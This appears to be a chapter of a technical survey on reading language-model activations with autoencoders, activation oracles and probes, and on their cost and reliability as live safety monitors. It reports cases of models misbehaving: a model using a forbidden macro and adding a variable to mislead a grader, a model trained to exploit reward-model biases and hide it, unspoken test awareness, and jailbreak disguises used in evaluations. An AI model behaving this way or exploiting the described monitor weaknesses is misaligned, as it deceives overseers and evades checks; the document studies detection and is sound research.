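An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, and those are hard to write for a model's unspoken reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't need them. It uses two copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it, about 500 tokens at most. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reasoning is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its content.

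If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the rebuilt vector, training minimises the average of $\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$. The reported score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

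The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because gradients don't pass through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so the team first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a model would need to keep track of at a given point in a text. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, far more than an activation oracle needs.

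This objective doesn't require the description to be true because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the score only compares vectors. The two copies could even develop a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

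Copying the input is another way to score well. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a verbalizer that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. A high score can therefore come largely from repeating the text, although the quoting did not clearly hurt results on the paper's other tests.

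Anthropic has used the method in audits before releasing its models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable to its code indicating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it.

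A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its developers had trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent had to discover that the model was deliberately exploiting known biases.

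Agents that could use the sparse autoencoder and talk to the model sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data, but the autoencoder didn't reliably help in any configuration. When agents could search the documents from the first training stage, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

There are reasons for caution about this result. The team chose the layer based on earlier work that had located the relevant concept, and the output of an autoencoder for a later layer never mentioned reward models. The team also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it, but this change also favours tools that provide such evidence.

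An autoencoder may not need retraining for every new version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for the original model worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss in FVE.

### Reading through sixteen concepts

With both designs so far, it is hard to tell which part of an activation produced an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by limiting what the reader receives. Working at the research organisation Transluce, they put a sparse encoder between the target model and the reader:

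$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The encoder resembles a TopK SAE. For each token of Llama-3.1-8B, it scores 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 with the highest scores, and turns them back into a vector. The reader, called the decoder here, never receives the original activation $a$. Because the encoder runs without the question, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

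The encoder and decoder first learn together from web text. The target model reads two consecutive passages of 16 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. This training favours concepts that help predict what comes next, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the current activation. The encoder is then frozen while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as their job.

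On gender and age, which were held out from training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader with access to the full activations, provided the first stage used at least 36 million tokens. A decoder with a ready-made SAE as its encoder did poorly. Sixteen concepts per token were enough for this task, but only if the encoder learned them together with the decoder.

The limit of 16 concepts mattered more in a test on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways, gave each reader the activations from the prompt, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful act in 50% of cases, while every other method recognised it in fewer than 30%. With another disguise, removing the encoder at test time more than tripled the success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out useful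 information. All these rates are somewhat optimistic because the team tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and disguise.

The team also gave the target model a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a hard question about prime numbers. When asked, the model usually invented a clever calculation, while the decoder and the LatentQA reader often revealed the shortcut. But the shortcut was in the user's message, so another language model could have found it by reading the conversation.

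A developer can check a surprising answer from the decoder against the active concepts. When the target model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. A concept described as covering legal contexts was among the most active for 48 of the 50 requests. This is weaker evidence for the decoder's answer than it seems, because the concept's description also lists full stops and references to future events.

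The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of such cases. Date-related concepts were highly active in over 90% of them. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

### From an answer to a score

To use a reader as a critic, a developer asks a question with two possible answers and compares their probabilities. Just before it answers, the reader assigns every possible next token a number, its logit. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the logits of the two answers, the probability of "yes" when only these two are allowed is

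$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}).$$

This has the same form as the output of a linear probe, and the resemblance goes further. A language model usually computes each logit as a dot product between its final vector $g$ and a fixed weight vector for that token, so

$$z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot g.$$

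The last step is therefore a linear probe on the reader's own activations. The reader does all the computation between the target model's activation and $g$, so a good score from a reader is weaker evidence about the target model than the same score from a linear probe.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an activation oracle to judge whether a model takes itself to be in an evaluation or in real use. The oracle is asked the question with the options in both orders, and the logit differences are averaged. Suppose the activation favours "evaluation" by 0.8, but the oracle adds 1.5 to whichever option comes last. The difference is then −0.7 when "evaluation" comes first and +2.3 when it comes last, so the two orders would lead to opposite verdicts. Averaging them cancels the bias and gives 0.8.

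Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers to answer questions, and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the results by about 10% in either direction. A developer can write a new question without labelled texts, but needs them to set a threshold, and should set it again after changing the wording.

A natural language autoencoder can't be asked a question, so a second model has to grade its descriptions. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This rule is a form of max pooling and has the same weakness, which is that a single false alarm flags the whole transcript. If 0.1% of descriptions were false alarms, independently of one another, the rule would wrongly flag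 4.9% of transcripts.

The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The share it flagged fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, which supports the view that the method detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

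The autoencoder did worse on a test in which the model could resort to blackmail. The model openly wrote about its suspicions more often than the autoencoder detected them, partly because 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage that mentioned them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the rates as probabilities, and note that a linear probe might do the same job.

The value $p$ from an oracle needs similar caution. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often give a wrong answer where they should give none. Asking the oracle how sure it is may not help, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether it is right. Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts,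 according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so a confident "no" may mean only that the oracle can't put the concept into words.

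## Does a reader model report what the activations hold, or guess?

A reader model produces a fluent answer whether or not the activations support it. Suppose the target model processes a message in which Maria Silva asks the way to the Louvre, and a reader then answers that she is in Paris, speaks Portuguese and works as a nurse. The reader may have recovered the word "Louvre" from the activations and worked out Paris itself. It may have inferred that she speaks Portuguese from its own knowledge of surnames, even if the target model never made that connection. It may have made up the nursing job.

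A reader model can answer correctly by recovering the message's text from the activations, but another language model could get the same answer by reading the message. If the reader answers from its own knowledge, it can be wrong about the target model even when the answer is true of the world. The reader may also invent an answer that looks just like a correct one, so the user needs another way to detect inventions.

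### When the text alone is enough

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark that earlier work had used to evaluate readers, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The benchmark covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For example, the target model processes a text that names a country, and the reader has to name the country's currency. If the task required information from inside the target model, a model given only the text should do worse than the reader.

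The ordinary model, given the text and the question, did at least as well as either reader model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model and a reader trained on LatentQA were each right 64% of the time, and an untrained reader was right 38% of the time. On Ministral-8B, the ordinary model scored 68%, the trained reader 61% and the untrained reader 27%. The untrained reader did worst even though it had one attempt for each of its layers and was counted as right if any attempt was correct.

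Li and colleagues then checked whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, and gave its reconstructions to the ordinary model along with the questions. With activations from every token, this two-step method again averaged 64%. With a single activation, the reconstructions were much poorer, and the method matched the untrained reader on only about half of the tasks.

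The benchmark can't rule out that trained readers work by recovering the text, though this doesn't prove that they do. The same problem affects tests closer to real use. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tried the public oracles for Qwen3 on tasks unlike the oracles' training data. Text recovery could explain many of the apparent successes, as one would expect from oracles that spend most of their training predicting nearby tokens. Other answers were too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles produced confident but made-up details.

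In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues responded with training questions that are harder to answer from text. They had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The answer was not supposed to be clear from the text of the first part, but it could plausibly be read from that part's activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes raised it to 0.435.

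One of those tests takes activations from the same tokens preceded by different text, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether its answer changes. An oracle that recovers only those tokens would give the same answer each time. But an oracle could still pass by recovering the preceding text, since attention carries some of that text into the activations.

In an early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the oracle's tasks but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, an oracle would have no advantage over a text reader for monitoring. It could still help locate information within a model, or compare models with different weights that receive the same text.

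### Facts that exist only in the weights

A test can rule out text recovery only if its answers aren't in the text. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews that contain these facts. The test text doesn't state these facts, so a reader model that has never seen the biographies or interviews can get them only from the activations or by guessing.

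The test has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the person's name, so a good guesser can do well. The second shuffles the facts between people. In the third, even the answers are made up. The table gives averages over the six attributes for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Facts learned by the target model | Ordinary model, text only | Untrained reader | Reader trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
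| Shuffled between people | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained reader did best when stereotypes gave the right answer and almost completely failed when they didn't. The untrained reader's 12% came mostly from sports and board games, which Li and colleagues attribute to luck, since there are few possible answers and the reader gets many attempts. When readers were given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, because they were reporting their own associations.

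Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the reader but not to the target model. A reader that reported only what the target model had learned would have scored zero. The trained reader averaged 27% and the untrained one 37%. When the target model had learned such facts too, the figures were 24% and 35%, so the readers did no better. This latter test had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so lucky guesses explain part of the score.

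The zeros are weaker evidence against the reader than they appear. Naming a made-up food requires the reader to produce a word it has never encountered, which is much harder than choosing between pizza and sushi. The activations may also lack the fact, because a model that has learned someone's favourite food doesn't necessarily retrieve it whenever that person's name comes up. A reader can't report what the target model hasn't yet computed.

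In response, Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of PersonaQA, because the original data were not public. They used 100 people with shuffled attributes and wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each. A model fine-tuned on these texts received only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and an oracle trained on the original model had to name the person's favourite food or another attribute from the fine-tuned model's activations. On the open models, the full oracle was about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the choice of training data for the oracle made no measurable difference.

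The 14% is hard to judge because many answers belonged to only three to five people, too few to train a linear probe that would show how much the activations contain. On a related dataset where Li and colleagues could train one, the probe reached only about 25%. The target models' own accuracy also depended on the question format. They answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time, but were close to chance when Karvonen and colleagues turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions.

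The improvement is still some evidence that the oracle reads the facts from the activations, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained them. But an untrained reader is a weak baseline, because training also teaches a reader to give short, specific answers, which makes lucky guesses more likely. A better control would run the same oracle on activations from the model before it was fine-tuned on the facts. If the oracle were more accurate on the fine-tuned model, the difference would have to come from the activations.

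### Which signs of confidence are useful?

A reader that often guesses could still be useful if the user knew which answers to trust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five measures of confidence on the Taboo task, in which each target model hides a secret word. They used oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, and tested each measure on 6,000 questions per oracle, covering 20 secret words. Without the activations, no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

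The simplest measure is the probability the oracle gives to the word it writes. The second is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one. For the third, the researchers ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. For the fourth, they ask the same question but take the probability of the label "very high" among five fixed labels. For the fifth, called forced choice, they score each of the 20 possible words and pick the most probable.

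The table gives the range over the four oracles. Here the AUC measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Correct answers | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice among 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 samples (temperature 1) | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the written word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
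| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Number written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

An oracle's written confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one example, the written confidence was 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer about a model hiding the word "blue", while agreement among samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

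Forced choice is much more accurate because nearly all wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password" instead, often copying from its own question or the target model's prompt. When Torrielli and colleagues scored the 20 candidates for these cases, the right word ranked first in 32% to 48% of them, so the oracle had often extracted information that its written answer didn't show.

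An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list, so agreement and the probability of the written word are the best options. Their AUCs are good enough to decide which answers to check first, but their actual values are less reliable without some labelled examples. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable sampling temperature, but the best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 depending on the oracle. For three of the four oracles, the researchers had also used known secrets to choose which layer to read, which this auditor couldn't do.

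Agreement can also serve as a filter. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the filter kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep 194 answers, 183 of them correct, compared with 466 correct answers without it. The filter is useful for finding a few reliable leads but unsuitable for finding every hidden secret.

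Neither result shows that agreement protects against a reader's own assumptions. A reader that associates Portuguese names with football might answer "football" ten times out of ten, even if the target model had learned that Maria Silva prefers tennis. The Taboo task hardly tests this, because a stereotype can't suggest the secret word. Repeating the calibration study on the shuffled version of PersonaQA would be useful, but it would need many more questions because so few answers there are correct.

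Some poor results on yes-or-no questions have a simpler cause, a badly placed threshold. Jakkli and colleagues found that the Qwen oracle was close to chance at detecting sycophancy, which is when a model tells users what they want to hear. Bauer and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.50 on a similar task but an AUC of 0.83. The oracle tended to answer "no" to everything, but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" was still a strong signal. A better threshold on that difference would recover much of the lost accuracy without further training.

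The number of activations also affects the quality of the answers. When asked to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it scored higher than the target model, which was asked the same question and given the full text. Invented answers also became less frequent as the oracle received more activations. Some vague or invented answers may therefore come from giving the oracle too few activations.

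### How specialised training can create blind spots

If a general oracle misses a model's secret, training another one on that particular model can make the problem worse, as Bersia and Gaintseva found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy, and one on activations from the original model. All the oracles answered the same general training questions, so only the source of the activations differed.

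The effect was largest for models fine-tuned only to give hints about their word. The table shows how often each kind of oracle found the word, averaged over several kinds of prompt. In the last column, close associations also count as correct.

| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word | Word or close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
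| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was tied to a particular word rather than to a particular model. When a target model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. All oracles did worse on target models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences were smaller, but the specialised oracles still had no reliable advantage.

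The oracle probably misses the secret because it learned to ignore anything that is always present. The leaf model's activations may carry a trace of "leaf" even when the conversation is about something else. During the oracle's training, the correct answers are about the tone of a conversation or the truth of a statement, and almost never about leaves, so ignoring the trace makes its answers more accurate.

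Some information about the hidden word remains inside the oracle. A linear probe on one of its later layers could still identify the word far more often than chance, although the probe may partly recognise which fine-tuned copy the activations came from. Bersia and Gaintseva found stronger evidence by removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23. The oracle then gave the hidden word a higher probability again, more consistently than when they removed changes in other layers. So the training seems to have altered how the oracle turns information into an answer.

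An auditor should therefore prefer an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it acquired the suspected trait. This works only if such a version is available, and it may not be if the model picked up the trait in its first stage of training. The advice also conflicts with Li and colleagues' suggestion that a reader may need the same training data as the target model. Knowing the facts lets a reader name them, even when the target model doesn't know them.

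The study covers one model and five words, and the oracles' training included no questions about the secret. A developer who knows what to look for could add such questions. But when Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks with labelled answers, the oracles matched linear probes and never clearly beat them, and probes take less compute.

### Does rebuilding the activation prevent invention?

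Natural language autoencoders seem to offer a check that oracles lack, because a description unrelated to the activation leads to a poor reconstruction. But the reconstruction score covers the whole description, and a false claim can improve the score.

Suppose one dimension of an activation stands for Korean history and another for a particular Korean king, and the activation is $(1, 0)$. The reconstructor might produce $(0.6, 0)$ from a true but vague description, with a squared error of 0.16. If the description also falsely claims that the text names the king, the reconstructor might produce $(0.9, 0.2)$. The error falls to 0.05, so training would reward the false claim.

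Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such inventions. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced the false claim that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real historical source. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

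The team tested whether the reconstructor could identify false claims after training. They deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, but neighbouring activations have much in common, so they can lead to the same mistake.

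These checks all compare claims with the text, which the user can read anyway. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are the reason to use an autoencoder, but they can't be checked this way. The verbalizer and the reconstructor may also share an association between two ideas. The verbalizer can then mention one idea when the activation holds only the other, and this may barely reduce the accuracy of the reconstruction.

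Changing the activation and watching what the model does is a better test of such claims. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet and, according to the description, planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time.

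A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation at a single prompt token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

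The reward was visible in the prompt, so a reader with only the text could have guessed why the model chose even numbers. The intervention adds evidence that this part of the description corresponds to something the model uses. Each of the other claims in the description would need its own experiment.

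## How do these critics run on live traffic, and what do they cost?

On live traffic, a critic has to score every exchange, often while the target model is still writing its reply, so there is no time to check the critic's claims by experiment. A linear probe that reads every layer adds roughly 1/80,000 to the target model's computation, whereas a reader model can double it. The best-documented live system, Anthropic's, therefore uses a probe to screen every exchange and sends about one in 18 to a larger classifier.

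### Judging a reply before it is finished

A critic meant to stop harmful replies must score the reply after each new token, based on the request and the part of the reply written so far (the prefix). If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply.

A running alarm flags an exchange if the score of any prefix crosses the threshold, so the verdict depends on the highest prefix score. The alarm therefore has max pooling's weakness on long texts, whatever pooling rule the probe uses. Developers should set the threshold using whole conversations about as long as the live ones, and count a conversation as flagged if any of its prefixes is.

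With a running score, detection also depends on where the harmful tokens appear. The attention probe described earlier missed ten harmful tokens among 99,990 benign ones. If those ten tokens come first, the running score is +6 and the probe detects them immediately, but if they come last, the score is still −0.96 and the probe misses them.

Training raises a different problem because the labels describe whole exchanges, not individual tokens. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same hundred harmless tokens and only one turns harmful. If the developer gives every token its exchange's label, the shared opening is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The prediction that minimizes cross-entropy on the opening is then a 0.5 probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful.

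### A loss that spares harmless openings

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a linear probe trained to avoid this. The probe joins the activations $\psi_t$ from all layers at token $t$ and computes a raw score, or logit, $z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$. During training, it averages the logits over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

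Averaging the logits across tokens limits the effect of a single odd token, but it also delays the alarm. If logits jump from −4 to +4 when the reply turns harmful, the average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token.

The second change is to the loss. Each token still has a cross-entropy against the exchange's label $y$, but the tokens no longer count equally:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

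BCE is the cross-entropy for one token, and the sum starts at the first token with a full window. The temperature $\tau$ was 1. Tokens that the probe scores as harmful get nearly all the weight.

The table shows the effect on exchanges with 120 scored tokens, where every smoothed logit is either −4 or +4.

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 100 tokens at −4, then 20 at +4 | 3.35 | 0.02 |
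| Harmful, all tokens at −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, all tokens at −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, 5 tokens at +4 | 0.18 | 3.99 |

In the first row, the probe does what a developer wants, but equal weights penalise it heavily for its scores on the harmless opening. Softmax weights remove this penalty but still penalise a probe that never raises an alarm on a harmful exchange. They also penalise five wrong tokens in a harmless exchange about as much as missing a harmful exchange, which is appropriate when a single threshold crossing stops the reply.

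Unlike the weights in McKenzie and colleagues' softmax pooling, these apply to the losses, so the probe keeps a separate prediction for every token.

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The team did not try the moving average in training.

### Which parts of the design matter

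The team tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The exchanges came from red-teamers, whom Anthropic pays to look for ways around its safeguards. The team set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measured the attack success rate, which is how often a harmful reply got through without being flagged at any point.

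The probe had the highest attack success rate without smoothing or softmax weights. Adding either one lowered the rate, and adding both lowered it most. Two other losses did worse. One used the highest probability so far as the prediction for each prefix, which matches how a running alarm works but sends the training signal through only one token at a time. The other shifted gradually from ordinary predictions to that maximum. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and shorter or much longer ones did worse.

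Reading all layers gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and every smaller selection of layers tested gave a higher rate. This is stronger evidence for reading many layers than the modest accuracy gains on maths reasoning. The two results are compatible, because a small improvement in ranking can matter a lot when the threshold allows almost no false alarms.

The probe beat the smaller of two text classifiers, an internal model, and nearly matched the larger, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a drawback that does not show up when the threshold is set on general chats. The exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, so the test is little evidence of how the probe would perform on the very long prompts where several of Kramár and colleagues' probes failed.

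Training used soft labels, which were probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the available exchanges did not help.

### Updating an attention probe token by token

Kramár and colleagues update an attention probe's result during generation without going back over the text. They can do this because the probe's query vector is fixed, so earlier tokens' attention scores stay the same even though each new token changes the sum that the softmax divides by.

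As before, let $a_t$ be the attention score and $s_t$ the harmfulness score of token $t$. After $n$ tokens, the probe stores the sum $Z_n = \sum_{t \le n} e^{a_t}$ and the pooled score $A_n$. When the next token arrives, it computes

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{a_{n+1}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{e^{a_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta\,(s_{n+1} - A_n).$$

Suppose the first two tokens have attention scores of 0 and harmfulness scores of −1, so $Z_2 = 2$ and $A_2 = -1$. The third token has an attention score of 4 and a harmfulness score of +6. Then $Z_3 = 56.6$, $\beta = 0.965$ and $A_3 = -1 + 0.965 \times 7 = 5.75$, the same as a full recalculation. The running score $A$ is a moving average whose rate depends on how much attention the new token gets.

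The exponentials can become too large for the computer's number format. In 32-bit numbers, a single attention score above about 88 is enough. The probe therefore stores $\ell_n = \log Z_n$ and updates it with

$$\ell_{n+1} = m + \log\big(e^{\ell_n - m} + e^{a_{n+1} - m}\big), \qquad m = \max(\ell_n, a_{n+1}),$$

in which no exponent is ever positive. The weight becomes $\beta = e^{a_{n+1} - \ell_{n+1}}$.

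A ten-head probe therefore needs to store only 20 numbers, however long the text is, and its total computation grows in proportion to the text's length. Rolling-window attention also needs to store the scores of the last ten tokens and the highest window score so far. The method fails for probes with several layers of attention, where a new token can change how the probe treats earlier ones. With this update, monitoring replies takes little compute, but Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on users' inputs, so their results don't show how accurate the probes would be on replies.

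### Counting the operations

A linear probe that reads $d$ activations from each of $L$ layers performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or $2Ld$ operations per token. A language model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B with the smaller Gemma 3 4B run as a separate classifier. It puts the probe at $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096$, or about 377,000 operations, and the separate classifier at about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe figure assumes 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, but Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 5,376 (46 is the number of layers in Gemma 2 27B). With the correct sizes, the probe takes about 667,000 operations and the separate classifier about 12,000 times as many, so the probe still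 needs far less computation.

The next table shows the same calculation for other designs on Gemma 3 27B. The parameter counts for the two language models come from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Critic | Operations per token | Share of the target model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 11,000 | 0.00002% |
| Classifier on 16 JumpReLU SAE features | 172,000 | 0.0003% |
| Linear probe, all 62 layers | 667,000 | 0.001% |
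| Ten-head attention probe with a small network | 1.1 million | 0.002% |
| Classifier on a 16,000-feature TopK SAE | 172 million | 0.3% |
| Separate 4B language model | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| Separate model as large as the target | 54 billion | 100% |

The TopK SAE classifier uses a thousand times as much compute as the JumpReLU one because it has to calculate all 16,000 features to find the largest. With a JumpReLU SAE, only the 16 features that the classifier uses need to be calculated.

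McKenzie and colleagues' claim that probes reduce computation by six orders of magnitude also fits this arithmetic. Their probes read 8,192 numbers per token from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so a linear probe needs about 16,000 operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues found the probes about as accurate as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which need 16 to 24 billion operations per token.

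The separate 4B model also takes up about 8 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, while the all-layer probe's weights take up less than one megabyte.

### What a reader model would cost

An activation oracle for Gemma 3 27B would normally be a copy of that model, so it needs about 54 billion operations for each token or activation it processes. If the developer asks one 20-token question about 50 activations from a 1,000-token exchange, the oracle processes 70 positions and uses 7% as much compute as the target model used on the exchange. If it receives the activations of all 1,000 tokens, that figure rises to 102%.

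Asking a reader model the same question after every new token during generation would take 70 times as much compute as generating the tokens, and asking every 50 tokens would still take 1.4 times as much. Storing intermediate results could reduce these figures when the prompts overlap, but a reader would still need far more compute than a probe.

Natural language autoencoders need even more compute because they write long descriptions. To look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of 50 activations per transcript. At up to 500 tokens per description, this takes up to 25,000 generated tokens, or 25 times the target model's work on a 1,000-token exchange, and another model must then grade the descriptions. This is practical for an audit of a few hundred transcripts but not for all of a product's traffic.

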